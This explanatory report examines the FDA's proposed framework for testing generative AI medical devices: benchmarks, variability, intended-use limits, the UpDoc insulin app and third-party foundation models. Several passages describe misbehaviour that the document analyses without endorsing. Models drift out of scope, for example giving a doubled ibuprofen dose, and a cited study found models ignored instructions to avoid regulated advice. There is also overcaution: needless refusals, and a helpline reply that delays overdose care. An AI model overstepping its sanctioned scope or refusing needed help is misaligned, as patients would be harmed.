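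Training a model on medical text does not reliably make its answers less sensitive to wording. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) compares 16 open models, some general and some medical, on reworded diagnostic questions. The researchers used software to filter out rewordings that changed the meaning, and a clinical expert audited the rest. The medical models were sometimes more stable and sometimes less stable than general models of the same family and size.

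When a model is asked the same question repeatedly, its wording often changes more than its content. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026), one model produced a unique text in up to 99% of its runs, but each model's answers were close in meaning, with similarity scores of 0.94 to 0.97 out of 1. These scores are only partly reassuring, because most such measures would also rate two answers as very similar if they differed only in recommending 5 mg or 50 mg of a drug.

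The average score can also vary between runs, even with newer models. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured how well models support clinical claims with exact quotations, running each model three times on the same questions. GPT-5.4 mini scored 60.3%, 68.8% and 66.7%, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored between 75.6% and 81.3%. The study's main conclusions did not change, but a sponsor that had promised a score of at least 65% with the smaller model would have failed in the first run and passed in the next two.

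Bellibatlu and colleagues measured variation in models' actions rather than their answers. They gave two small open models 50 tasks in a simulated medical record system, such as ordering a test if a lab value was low, and ran each task five times without changing anything. With the larger model at a temperature of 0.7, 43 tasks led to an order in at least one run, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26 of these tasks, the model placed an order on some runs and none on others. In 28, the recorded value, the dose or the substance to be measured changed. At a temperature of 0.05, the orders still differed in 11 of 21 tasks, but their clinical content did not. The differences included sending the order to the wrong part of the record system.

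Bellibatlu and colleagues do not present these figures as general rates, and the models were weak, passing only 18–31% of the tasks. Their result about scoring applies more widely. In 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark recorded the same failure on all five runs even though the model did something different each time, so a reviewer who saw only the scores would have called its behavior consistent.

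One remedy is to run the model several times and take the majority answer. If each run is independent and right 90% of the time, a majority of three is right 97% of the time. But on a hard case that the model gets right in only 40% of runs, voting lowers the chance of a correct answer to 35%. Voting makes answers more consistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 gave the most consistent answers across wordings but was the least accurate model, at 33.0–43.5%. A sponsor therefore has to report both consistency and accuracy.

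### Borrowing from the assessment of clinicians

The idea of assessing AI systems the way medicine assesses its trainees predates the FDA's paper. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Eric Bressman and co-authors explored licensing such systems, arguing that generative models strain a device framework the FDA has used mostly for narrow tasks. They compared today's worries about hallucination and drift with late 19th-century worries about quack remedies and uneven training, according to *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* from Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

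Innolitics traces the FDA's version to three other articles, whose proposals either go further than the agency's or treat the idea as a distant prospect. *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) describes one of them, a *JAMA Health Forum* article by Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard. Patel and Blumenthal propose that an AI system take certification exams, work under expert supervision as a resident does, and requalify over time. They regard generative AI as "a novel form of intelligence, not a traditional medical device", and suggest that a public-private national board, rather than the FDA, might certify it. Google builds such systems, so it has a stake in how they are overseen.

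The *JAMA* article by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel is more specific. Bergman told Penn LDI that a system would have to match or beat the median score of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, plus any relevant specialty exams. After a period of supervised work, it would receive a license for a defined scope of practice, renewable every year or two. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel want Congress to create a new federal office to run the licensing. In *Nature Medicine*, Oscar Freyer and colleagues discussed qualifying AI agents like medical professionals as a long-term possibility. Their institute in Dresden, EKFZ for Digital Health, reports that they considered voluntary alternative pathways and adaptive regulation more realistic.

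The FDA's proposal borrows the exam and supervised practice from doctors' training, but it would not license devices the way doctors are licensed. The sponsor would still seek authorization for a device with a stated intended use. Even so, Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

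The exam would consist of benchmarks. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which a sponsor would select according to the device's intended use and risk:

| Area | Element | What a test might examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies | How soon the device escalates as a case develops, and whether it sends too few or too many people for care |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and to gradual drift off topic; needless refusals also count as failures |
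| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence where evidence is disputed or out of date |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and special populations |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analyzing information | Follow-up questions, and settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Quantities and measurements | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
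| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Whether users understand the output, and whether they trust it too readily |
| Generalizability | Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, paraphrases, reordered information and long conversations |
| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Demographics, dialects, accents and reading levels |
| Agentic systems only | Agentic competencies | Detecting tool errors and stopping for human approval before irreversible steps |

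The robustness element covers both wording and repeated runs. The FDA would test the finished device instead of the foundation model alone, which matters because prompts and retrieved documents can change the results. The agency also wants graders to be independent of the sponsor and the model's developer, even when the grader is a language model.

Automated grading would make a test with tens of thousands of conversations affordable. Innolitics, which builds such systems for clients, suggests having people grade 1,000 reports and using those reports to develop a model that grades the other 9,000. But earlier work by Bellibatlu and others found that rewording an automated grader's instructions also changes its grades. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) adds that automated measures can miss subtle clinical cues that experts notice. A sponsor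 would therefore need human graders to check a sample of the results, including some that the automated grader had passed.

### When the exam questions are public

According to Innolitics, the FDA sees three weaknesses in public benchmarks: contamination, saturation and a lack of representativeness. Contamination occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model trained on 40 of a test's 100 questions answers all of those correctly, but only 70% of the other 60. Its score of 82% overstates its performance on new questions by 12 percentage points. A sponsor that licenses its foundation model from another company may be unable to find out which questions were in the training data.

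A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score near the top, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, note that models often exceed 90% on licensing-style exam questions and short diagnostic cases, but that such tests do not measure how a model sets priorities when a doctor's time is short.

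A test may also fail to measure the skill its name suggests. In the pathology study, always choosing the most common answer letter would have scored 40.7% on one widely used set of questions. SlideChat did about as well when the researchers removed the slide or substituted the wrong one, so its score was little evidence of its ability to read slides. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers included "none of the above" as an option.

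According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the FDA asks whether independent organizations could keep test datasets away from developers and run parts of the assessment. Secret questions would limit contamination, and a shared exam would let reviewers compare devices, but neither would make the questions representative of real use. A shared exam on headaches might contain only clear, complete descriptions in standard English, while real users type fragments on a phone.

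### From the exam to the clinic

The FDA describes five forms of clinical confirmation, the second stage, and some suit a conversational device better than others. Innolitics presents the five in order of increasing rigor and patient exposure.

Retrospective evaluation, which uses past patients' data, works well for a program that summarizes records. The headache program, however, might ask a question that the original doctor never asked, and the old transcript would not contain the answer. In a shadow deployment, where outputs are hidden from staff, the headache program could only follow a conversation led by someone else, so the test would not show whether its own questions were good.

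In standardized patient interactions, trained actors play patients, as they do in medical schools. This method fits the three sources of variation best because an actor can present one case in several wordings, repeat the same words in a new session, and move on to a different case. But someone has to write the cases, so they contain only the surprises the writer thought of. In clinician adjudication, qualified clinicians judge how the device handled real cases, with or without knowing where each answer came from. A prospective study, sometimes a randomized trial, can show what happens to patients after they receive the device's advice.

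For outputs with no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". These standards could be very different, because a panel has time to discuss a case and correct individual mistakes, while the median clinician may be tired and rushed, and half of all clinicians do better. In Lim's X-ray study, the hospital radiologists' reports had a serious miss in 13.9% of ratings, so a device could have done better than the radiologists and still had many serious misses.

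Digital Health Insights reports that the FDA would also consider the combined performance of a clinician and device meant to work together. According to Wilson Sonsini, the agency also raises a comparison with the care a patient would have received without the device, which might mean a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. Whether the same test results count as a success could depend on which comparison is used. For example, a mediocre headache program could improve care in a town without a doctor but worsen it in a teaching hospital.

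How many cases a study needs is also unsettled, and the FDA asks for advice on it. Suppose the device gives acceptable advice in 92% of cases and clinicians do so in 90%. A study with separate patients in each group would need about 3,200 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Having the device and the clinicians judge the same cases could reduce that number, but a few dozen actors would still be far too few.

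### How far the comparison with physicians holds

Physicians also give different answers to the same case, and sometimes vary more than models do. Avnat and colleagues compared 137 doctors surveyed in 2017 with seven language models, each answering as 137 simulated doctors. Both rated how likely they were to discuss various preventive services with a patient. For one patient on a short visit, the doctors' ratings had a median standard deviation of 1.39 points on a five-point scale, against 0.55 for the models. The doctors varied more in all four scenarios. It would be unfair to reject a device for a degree of variation that the medical profession accepts among doctors. However, the study does not measure how much a model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated, since each simulated doctor had a different background.

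The same results show a danger in uniformity. On short visits, 38% of the doctors rated diet, exercise and weight advice a high priority, but only 8.8% of the simulated doctors did. A doctor who neglects such advice affects her own patients, who may hear it from someone else, whereas every copy of a device has the same habit. A licensing board can tolerate some weaknesses in individual doctors because different doctors have different ones, but this makes less sense for a product that thousands of clinics use.

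Examiners also learn less from a model's exam score than from a person's. Someone who passes a medical licensing exam has usually spent years with patients and acquired skills that the exam doesn't test. An early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US exam in 2023 without any such experience. A resident can also learn from a supervisor's correction, while a device usually keeps making the same mistake until the developer changes the software, which then needs testing again.

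A device can answer 44,700 exam questions in a short time, which no doctor could do, and the copy on sale can match the one that was tested. The FDA could therefore require much stronger evidence of consistency from a device than any board requires from a doctor. A standard modeled too closely on human exams would fail to use this advantage.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) object to the word "competency." The Chamber, a business federation, wants sponsors to test particular tasks within a device's intended use and record where the device is unreliable, without suggesting that it has general, human-like competence. The FDA's position may be close to this in practice, since the agency would choose its elements to fit each device. One clear advantage of the Chamber's wording is that it describes what the sponsor tested,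 as in "the program recognized 297 of 300 emergencies." A hospital told that "the program is competent in emergencies" might assume more than the tests showed.

### Who decides what counts as passing

The test needs a pass mark, but the FDA does not discuss how to write the design requirements behind it. Lenz suggests that this question should have come before risk and testing. At the agency's advisory meeting in November 2024, Deloitte raised the "difficulty defining errors" in generative AI, according to the FDA's summary.

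The headache program could meet a requirement to send at least 99% of emergencies to hospital by sending everybody, so there must also be a limit on false alarms. Somebody then has to decide how many unnecessary hospital visits to accept for each hemorrhage detected. Medical guidelines list the symptoms that need urgent care, but they rarely specify how often a program may overlook them.

The requirements must also specify which variations matter. "Go to the emergency department now" and "You need emergency care immediately" are the same advice, while "See a doctor within 24 hours" is not. Suppose the sponsor tests each emergency case ten times and passes the case only if the advice is right every time. A program that is right in 99% of independent runs would pass about 90% of the cases (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904). It would meet a 99% target for runs but fall well short of a 99% target for cases.

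The first company to bring such a program through De Novo review would have to propose a pass mark. If the FDA accepted it and wrote it into the special controls for that type of device, later sponsors would have to meet it too.

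## Uncertain limits of a device's intended use

A passing score applies only to the purpose for which the sponsor tested the device. If the headache program also starts advising patients on medication, its score for recognizing emergencies is no evidence that the new advice is safe. Eglovitch reports that the FDA calls this risk "uncertainty in the bounds of a device's intended use". The agency had raised the problem in November 2024, when Aldo Badano presented its view to its outside advisers and listed defining the scope of products among the main challenges, according to the FDA's summary of the meeting.

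### What depends on the intended use

In law, a product's intended use is the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labeling. The FDA explained in its 2024 briefing for its advisers that this intent may be shown by the company's statements, the product's design, or the circumstances of its distribution.

Suppose the sponsor of the bleed detector states that its program helps radiologists decide which adult head scans to read first. Under the 510(k) route, the predicate must be a device with the same purpose. The test scans must come from adults, and the sponsor may advertise the program only as a way to sort the queue. To add children, the sponsor would need children's scans. To sell the program as a replacement for the radiologist's reading, it would need much stronger evidence, because nobody would check the scans for bleeds the program missed. It would probably also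 need a different route to market.

A new device can use the 510(k) route only if it has the same intended use as its predicate and its technology doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. In the 2024 briefing, the FDA thought a generative device would probably raise different questions from a non-generative predicate, even with the same intended use. If the intended use is uncertain, the reviewer has trouble even choosing a risk class.

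### Devices that cannot leave their task

The bleed detector accepts only the pixels of a scan and outputs only a flag, so a user cannot ask it about insulin. d-Nav, an insulin calculator the FDA also cleared, is confined in a similar way. The patient enters glucose readings on a keypad or through a linked meter and gets back the next dose, with no way to ask about a rash.

The way a device is built does not prevent every misuse. A hospital could run a child's scan through a bleeding detector meant for adults, and unless the software checks the patient's age, it would flag the scan or not, as usual. The result might be wrong, but it would still be about bleeding. A developer can also list most of these misuses in advance, such as scans from the wrong age group, scanner or part of the body.

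A general model can have abilities beyond a product's intended use. The FDA noted in its 2024 briefing that the same foundation model could identify tumor tissue in a biopsy image and run a chatbot that discusses the image with a user. If a company labels and sells its product only for the first function, the model is still capable of the second.

The briefing illustrates the consequences with a phone app that asks users which herb and drug they want to take together, then shows any interactions reported in the published literature. The FDA generally does not enforce the device rules against such an app because the risk is low. If a company rebuilt the app around a generative model, it might also direct users to a different combination of herb and drug. The app would then be giving treatment advice, which the FDA does regulate, even though its label might not have changed.

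Covington notes that the August paper does not settle which generative functions count as devices. Hall Render advises companies to consider the outputs their products are likely to produce, as well as their official statements of purpose. Crowell & Moring recommends that companies recheck any earlier conclusion that their tools fall outside the FDA's authority.

Some researchers doubt that regulators can still rely on a device's stated purpose. Tech Policy Press' *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* quotes a group who think generative and agentic tools can do enough different tasks to "seriously challenge the traditional intended use framework". *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* describes a similar problem under European law, which requires a company to define, estimate, reduce and monitor its device's risks. A company can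 adapt a general model to one medical task, but the model keeps other abilities whose risks are hard to define in advance.

### From a symptom to a dose

Suppose the FDA had authorized the headache program only to tell adults with a headache how soon to seek care. A woman asks it what usually causes headaches late in the day, and the program lists eye strain, dehydration and muscle tension. A health leaflet might contain the same information, and on its own this answer might not count as a device function.

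She then describes her own headache, which has been dull and on both sides of her head for three days, with no fever, weakness or change in vision. The program tells her the headache can wait for a routine appointment and lists the symptoms that would make it urgent. The sponsor tested this kind of advice, and the FDA reviewed it.

Next she asks what she can take in the meantime, and the program answers that many people use acetaminophen or ibuprofen. This answer goes beyond the reviewed use, because the sponsor submitted evidence about when to seek care but none about treatment. Some reviewers might place the limit after this answer, since a nurse who told a patient to wait would probably mention painkillers too.

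The woman says that she takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and that two 200 mg tablets of ibuprofen have not helped. She asks whether she can take more, and the program tells her to take 600 mg every six hours. That is 2,400 mg a day, twice the usual nonprescription maximum. Ibuprofen can also raise blood pressure and, taken with lisinopril, harm the kidneys. The program's answer is clearly outside the reviewed use, even if it adds "talk to your doctor."

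Each question in this conversation followed naturally from the previous answer, with no attempt to trick the program. A safeguard that checked messages one at a time might let "Can I take more?" through because it names neither a drug nor a dose. Crowell & Moring report that the FDA is therefore considering assessing conversational devices over realistic sequences of messages, including those that begin with information and end by directing the patient to act.

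### Instructions, filters and refusals

The simplest safeguard is a standing instruction to discuss only how soon the patient should seek care. The model receives this instruction as text before the patient's messages. The instruction lowers the probability of words that would begin an answer about doses, but not to zero.

*Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested whether two popular language models would give the kind of decision support that requires FDA authorization. The models readily did so across a range of scenarios, despite instructions to follow the FDA's guidance. The published version, *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output* (2025), suggested that such models need regulation if they enter formal clinical use.

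The researchers were trying to get this advice, and they tested general models instead of a finished device with safeguards. Newer models may also follow instructions better. The result therefore does not show how often a patient would receive such advice from a product on sale today, but it is good evidence that a sponsor cannot rely on an instruction alone.

Language models have tended to follow instructions less reliably as a conversation grows, and they can confuse details from earlier in it. In one example, a user asked about several patients' symptoms in turn, and the model mixed up the patients and gave a wrong answer.

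The risk would accumulate even if the model did not get worse. If it leaves its scope in 1% of replies, independently each time, the chance of at least one such reply in a conversation of 20 is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18, or 18%

If the rate is 1% for the first ten replies and 3% for the next ten, the chance rises to about 33%. A test of single questions would miss both effects and score the program at 99%.

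Developers can add a separate filter that blocks questions or draft answers outside the device's purpose. Suppose patients send the headache program 10,000 questions, of which 500 are outside its purpose, and the filter classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It blocks 475 of the 500 and lets 25 through. It also wrongly blocks 5% of the 9,500 questions within its purpose, or another 475, so half of the questions it blocks should have been allowed.

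A stricter filter would block more of the dosing questions, but it would also turn away more patients with appropriate questions. For example, it might block a message that mentions blood pressure tablets, even though a history of high blood pressure can affect how urgent a headache is.

Because of this trade-off, needless refusals count as failures in the FDA's proposed test of scope. Innolitics reports that the test would also include inputs meant to push the device off its task. A sponsor would need to include ordinary questions as well, because a device that refuses anything unusual could do well on the hostile inputs alone.

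Some questions outside a device's purpose still need a response. If a patient tells the headache program that she has crushing chest pain, it should send her to emergency care, because she could die if it only declines to answer. The test therefore has to distinguish between answering, declining and referring urgently, and somebody has to decide beforehand which response each question needs.

### UpDoc's conversation and its fixed protocol

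Another approach is to keep the generative model from making the medical decision. UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, appears to work this way. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route on 23 December 2025 (K253281), with d-Nav as the predicate. The FDA's clearance summary (2025) describes a phone app for patients, a web portal for clinicians, and cloud software with a "Conversation Service" and a "Clinical Service".

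Neither this summary nor the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a language model. The company, UpDoc (2026), announced in June that it had the first FDA-cleared medical software in which large language models interact with patients. According to *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm sets the dose. The table combines these accounts.

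| Task | Who or what does it | Generative? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the insulin, glucose target, dose limits and adjustment rules | The clinician, in the web portal | No |
| Collecting glucose readings, doses taken, meals and symptoms | The patient, by keypad, voice or chat; a connected device can also supply glucose readings | Voice and chat, according to Steptoe |
| Calculating the next dose | Cloud software that applies the clinician's rules | No |
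| Responding to a symptom that is not in the plan | A fixed rule that locks the system and tells the patient to seek medical attention | No |
| Giving the patient the instruction | The app, including by voice or chat | The FDA's documents do not specify |

In this design, the language model does not influence the dosing rules, but the rules can still produce a wrong dose if the model passes on a wrong number. Suppose a patient who takes 20 units of insulin reports a glucose reading of "one-eighteen" and the program records 180. If the target range is 80–130 mg/dL, a reading of 118 requires no change, while 180 could lead to an increase. UpDoc's default safeguard limits each change to 20%, so one error could raise the dose to 24 units at most. Three consecutive increases could raise it to about 35 units (20 × 1.2³), unless the clinician had set a lower maximum.

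Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) also identifies collecting and transferring facts as the main risk in such a design. The FDA's two documents give no rate for such errors. UpDoc tested its software, its cybersecurity and whether people could use the app safely, but the clearance involved no clinical testing. Its founders had led an earlier Stanford trial, which Innolitics identifies as a randomized study of a voice-based insulin program in 2021 and 2022.

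The protocol also locks UpDoc whenever a patient reports a symptom that is not in her plan, and the FDA's summary lists no exception for trivial symptoms. A patient with a runny nose might have to contact a doctor before the app would adjust her insulin again. This caution may be justified to avoid an inappropriate dose increase, but the headache program could not work this way because it has to interpret symptoms. UpDoc only records whether symptoms are present and applies rules that a clinician has already chosen.

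The FDA concluded that UpDoc raised no new issues of safety or effectiveness compared with d-Nav. That is hard to reconcile with the agency's 2024 warning about generative devices, unless reviewers saw the dosing rules as the core of the product and the conversation as a way to enter data. The terms of the clearance support this interpretation, since they allow certain planned changes without a new submission, including new languages and input methods, but require every change to preserve the "deterministic insulin dosing logic".

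The same interpretation could explain why the government told MedTech Dive, nine months after the clearance, that the FDA had not authorized a generative AI-enabled device. The FDA's definition requires generative AI to be integral to such a device. According to the 2024 briefing, it is integral if it plays a critical role in the device's primary functions or directly enables its output. A patient could enter her readings in UpDoc by keypad, and the software would calculate the same dose without the language model.

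There are other possible explanations. The public documents do not show whether the version the FDA reviewed contained a language model. In June, Innolitics also thought the company might be announcing a newer clearance, but the law firms Steptoe and McGuireWoods connected the announcement to the December clearance, and Innolitics did too by August. The spokesperson's statement may also have been too broad, since MedTech Dive reported in August only that most authorized AI devices do not use generative AI.

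The definition is the most likely explanation, but that depends on what happens in the last row of the table. If the language model writes the sentence that tells a patient her dose, it could turn 12 units into 20, so it would be hard to argue that the model is not integral to the output. That argument is much stronger if the app only reads out the number the dosing software supplies.

UpDoc's announcement also describes a much broader product than the FDA's documents do. The clearance covers insulin management for adults with type 2 diabetes, while the announcement describes a platform that adjusts medications, helps with lab orders and coordinates with care teams. Some of these tasks may not need clearance, so the difference does not show that UpDoc broke any rule. But a hospital that reads "FDA-cleared" in the announcement could assume that the agency reviewed the whole platform.

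## Limited visibility into third-party foundation models

The third risk the FDA names, in Eglovitch's wording, is "limited visibility into underlying third-party foundation models". Some companies may build a model from scratch, but MedTech Dive reports that others start from an existing one, which can make it hard for both the device maker and the FDA to know how the model works. Hospitals can also lack information. The FDA's public documents on UpDoc do not mention a language model, so a hospital cannot learn from them who built the model or what the builder trained it on.

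### Who controls and sees each part

Suppose the sponsor of the headache program rents a language model from another company. A patient types a message into the interface. The sponsor's software finds relevant passages in a collection of medical guidelines (retrieval), adds them and the sponsor's standing instructions (the prompt) to the message, and sends it all to a hosting company's computers. The model, which its developer has already trained on an enormous body of text, runs on those computers and writes an answer. The sponsor's filter, one of the guardrails, checks the answer before the patient sees it.

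The table shows a typical arrangement, though contracts differ.

| Part | Who controls it | What the sponsor can see | What the FDA can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Model developer | A general description, if the developer publishes one | The same description |
| Base model | Model developer | Its answers and the developer's published documents | The same documents, plus the sponsor's test results |
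| Hosting platform | Hosting company, often the developer | The settings, version names and logs that the contract provides | What the sponsor passes on |
| Prompts | Sponsor | Its own prompts, but perhaps not instructions the host adds | The sponsor's prompts, on request |
| Retrieval | Sponsor | The documents and the search method | The same, on request |
| Guardrails | Sponsor and model developer | Its own filters in full, the developer's only through their effects | The sponsor's filters, on request |
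| Interface | Sponsor | Everything | Everything, on request |

An FDA reviewer who wants to know about the training data can ask the sponsor, but the sponsor may have nothing to hand over.

The developer's decisions also affect the parts of the device that the sponsor controls. Hall Render notes that a third-party model may determine when a device refuses to answer, which content policies it follows and how it formats its output. For example, a patient might tell the headache program that she has taken 20 acetaminophen tablets since yesterday. She needs emergency care, because an overdose can destroy the liver before symptoms appear. The developer may have trained the model to treat such messages as possible self-harm and reply with a helpline number. That reply might be reasonable for a general chatbot, but it could delay her treatment. The sponsor would discover the problem only if it tested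 such a message.

Some developers publish their model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. A sponsor can then run the model on its own computers, without relying on a hosting company, and keep the same version for as long as it likes. However, the weights don't include a list of the training documents.

### What the makers of earlier devices knew

The company behind the bleed detector collected its own training scans. It knows which hospitals and scanners they came from, how old the patients were, and which radiologists labeled them, so it can tell a reviewer how many scans came from patients over 80. It can also compare patient IDs to make sure no patient's scans are in both the training set and the test set.

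Developers of earlier devices, such as medical imaging software, also often start with a network that someone else trained on everyday photographs. But that network can't detect a bleed until the device developer trains it on labeled scans, whereas a language model already has medical abilities that the developer didn't give it.

Hospitals saw little of this information even for earlier devices, because the public summaries often left it out. When a device uses a third-party foundation model, the sponsor and the FDA may lack the information too.

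Device makers also have long experience with software they did not write. The bleed detector runs on an operating system and might store its results in a commercial database. In guidance that dates from 1999, the FDA asks sponsors to identify off-the-shelf software components and their versions, explain what they do, test them within the device and consider what happens if they fail. If a failure could cause serious harm, the sponsor should show that the supplier developed the software properly, for example by auditing the supplier.

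Commentators disagree about whether rules of this kind are enough for generative AI. Lenz thinks the discussion paper's suggestions for design, development and premarket controls appear to fit within existing processes. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, argued after the FDA's 2024 advisory meeting that the agency could already regulate generative products, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its pathways.

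The older rules work well for a database because the sponsor can specify exactly what it must do. If the database stores a score of 0.83 and later returns 0.83, it matters little that the sponsor can't see the code. Nobody can specify advice about headaches as exactly. The sponsor can describe good advice in general terms and give examples, but much of the medical judgment comes from the third-party model.

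### Unexplained outputs and undocumented models

A sponsor may be unable to explain why a model gave a particular answer. The sponsor may also not know what data the developer used to train the model or how the developer tested it. People call both problems a lack of transparency, but they have different causes and remedies.

The bleed detector's output is hard to explain even though its training is well documented. Its network combines millions of numbers to turn a scan into a score of 0.83, and the company cannot restate that arithmetic as a medical reason. Some detectors highlight the pixels that most affected the score, but this doesn't show why those pixels mattered. A language model can write an explanation of its answer, but it generates the explanation one likely word at a time, like all its text, and the explanation may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

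Friedman, the Honigman lawyer, told MedTech Dive that generative AI is going beyond the point where people can "really see completely under the hood". People already couldn't fully explain the outputs of earlier deep-learning devices.

Conversely, suppose a company sells a formula that adds two points for high blood pressure and three for being over 75. Any doctor can follow the sum. But if the company will not disclose which patients it studied to choose the points, the doctor cannot judge whether the formula suits a pregnant patient.

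Explaining a neural network's outputs is an unsolved research problem that generative devices share with earlier devices. Missing documentation of training data is a much more serious problem for devices built on a third-party model, though a model developer that kept good records could fix it by sharing them.

### How missing information becomes a risk

A sponsor that cannot inspect a model's training data cannot rule out that the data included its test questions, which would inflate the score. For this reason, Innolitics has advised sponsors since July 2024 to check their test data prospectively. One remedy is to write new cases after the developer has finished training the model, but these cost more than public cases and stay new only if they don't enter the training data of later models. When the sponsor tests a hosted model, whether the cases stay new depends partly on what the contract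 allows the host to do with the sponsor's messages.

Weak spots for particular patients are harder to deal with. Suppose the training text contained very little about headaches in people with sickle cell disease, who have a raised risk of stroke, and the model wrongly reassures one in five of them. If they make up 2% of a 300-case test, there are six such cases. The chance that the program gets all six right is

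0.8^6 ≈ 0.26, or 26%

The sponsor could test more of these patients if it knew to look. To show with the usual 95% confidence that the failure rate in one group is below about 2%, the sponsor needs 150 cases without a failure. Doing this for 40 groups, defined by illness, age, language and so on, would take 6,000 cases if each case counted toward only one group. If the developer's records pointed to five groups as likely weak spots, 750 cases would cover them. The records would help the sponsor decide where to start, but they would be an imperfect guide, because a model can do well on a subject with little training text and badly on one with plenty.

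The developer may also have found weaknesses in the model during its own testing. If it knows that the model confuses similar drug names in long conversations, each sponsor that doesn't hear about it has to discover the problem itself, possibly after a patient has been harmed.

A hospital may overestimate the protection it gets from using two products if it doesn't know that they share a foundation model. Suppose it uses two programs to check its discharge instructions, and each misses 5% of dangerous errors. If the misses are independent, the two together miss only 0.25%. If the programs rely on the same model and overlook the same errors, together they still miss 5%, so the second program adds no protection.

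One could argue that limited visibility into the foundation model doesn't matter if the sponsor tests the finished device well. Testing it on a large random sample of future patients would show the effect of gaps in the training data, even if nobody knew about those gaps.

This reply is nearly right for the bleed detector. But the headache program's sponsor has no such sample, so it has to choose test cases partly by judgment, and it chooses less well when it knows little about the model.

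### The foundation model master file

The FDA suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File as a remedy. According to Hall Render, a model developer or platform provider would send confidential information about a model directly to the FDA through the agency's existing master file program. The developer could then authorize a sponsor to reference the file in its submission. FDA reviewers would read the file alongside the sponsor's evidence, but the developer would not have to publish it or show it to the sponsor.

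Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that the FDA does something similar for drugs. A gel capsule maker may want to keep its ingredients secret from the drug companies it supplies, but the FDA needs to know them to assess a drug that uses the capsules.

Several sponsors could cite the same master file if its holder gave each of them permission. Wilson Sonsini sees this as more efficient, since reviewers could rely on one consistent set of information and sponsors would not have to reproduce information they may not have. Innolitics reports that the FDA had already suggested, in minutes from 2024, a master file for a model used as a component of another company's device. Suppliers of ordinary software components have long had the same option under the guidance on off-the-shelf software.

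According to Hall Render, a file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, the uses its developer supports, and its known limitations and failures. It could also contain results on health benchmarks and for patient subgroups, details of the guardrails, commitments about updates, and information on whether audit logs are available. Covington mentions model cards, in which developers summarize a model's properties, as one possible format.

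Some of this would address the gaps directly. Subgroup results might show that the model does badly on questions about sickle cell disease. Knowing where the training data came from would help a reviewer judge whether it was likely to include a public benchmark. A description of the guardrails might reveal the helpline reply to the acetaminophen message. A promise to announce updates would help with a separate problem, that the developer may change the model after the sponsor has tested it.

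Filing would not authorize the model for any medical use. The FDA authorizes devices for a stated intended use, which a general-purpose model does not have. A device's performance also depends on what the sponsor builds around the model, as Asgari and colleagues' experiments with prompts and workflows showed. Wilson Sonsini therefore doubts that a foundation model's own test scores could show that the finished device is competent. The sponsor would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently, Applied Clinical Trials reports.

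Confidentiality makes the file less useful to the sponsor. If a file shows that the model handles questions about children poorly, a reviewer could ask for more tests with children but might not be free to explain why. The sponsor would still have to identify its device's hazards and answer for them without reading the document that describes some of them. The FDA could then know more about those hazards than the sponsor does, unless the developer also agreed to share the file with the sponsor.

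### Whether developers would disclose enough

In Question 25, which Innolitics quotes, the FDA acknowledges developers' "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual assessment, supports this concern. It found that developers' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use their main models after release. They tended to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but the index found problems with how well they explained their methods, outside involvement, and reproducibility. Reporting was also weak on overlap between training and test data, which a sponsor needs to know about to rule out contamination.

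Individual companies may have changed less than the drop suggests, because the 2025 edition added new indicators and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. A company that publishes little might also tell a regulator more in confidence. Still, training data is among the subjects companies disclose least about, and an FDA reviewer would particularly want to know about it.

A confidential file would reduce a model developer's fear of helping competitors, but the developer would still have other reasons not to provide one. It would have to assemble the file and keep it current, and a detailed inventory of training data could be awkward for a developer facing copyright lawsuits. Much of the benefit would go to the sponsor, and medical devices are probably a small market for a company that sells a general-purpose model to many industries.

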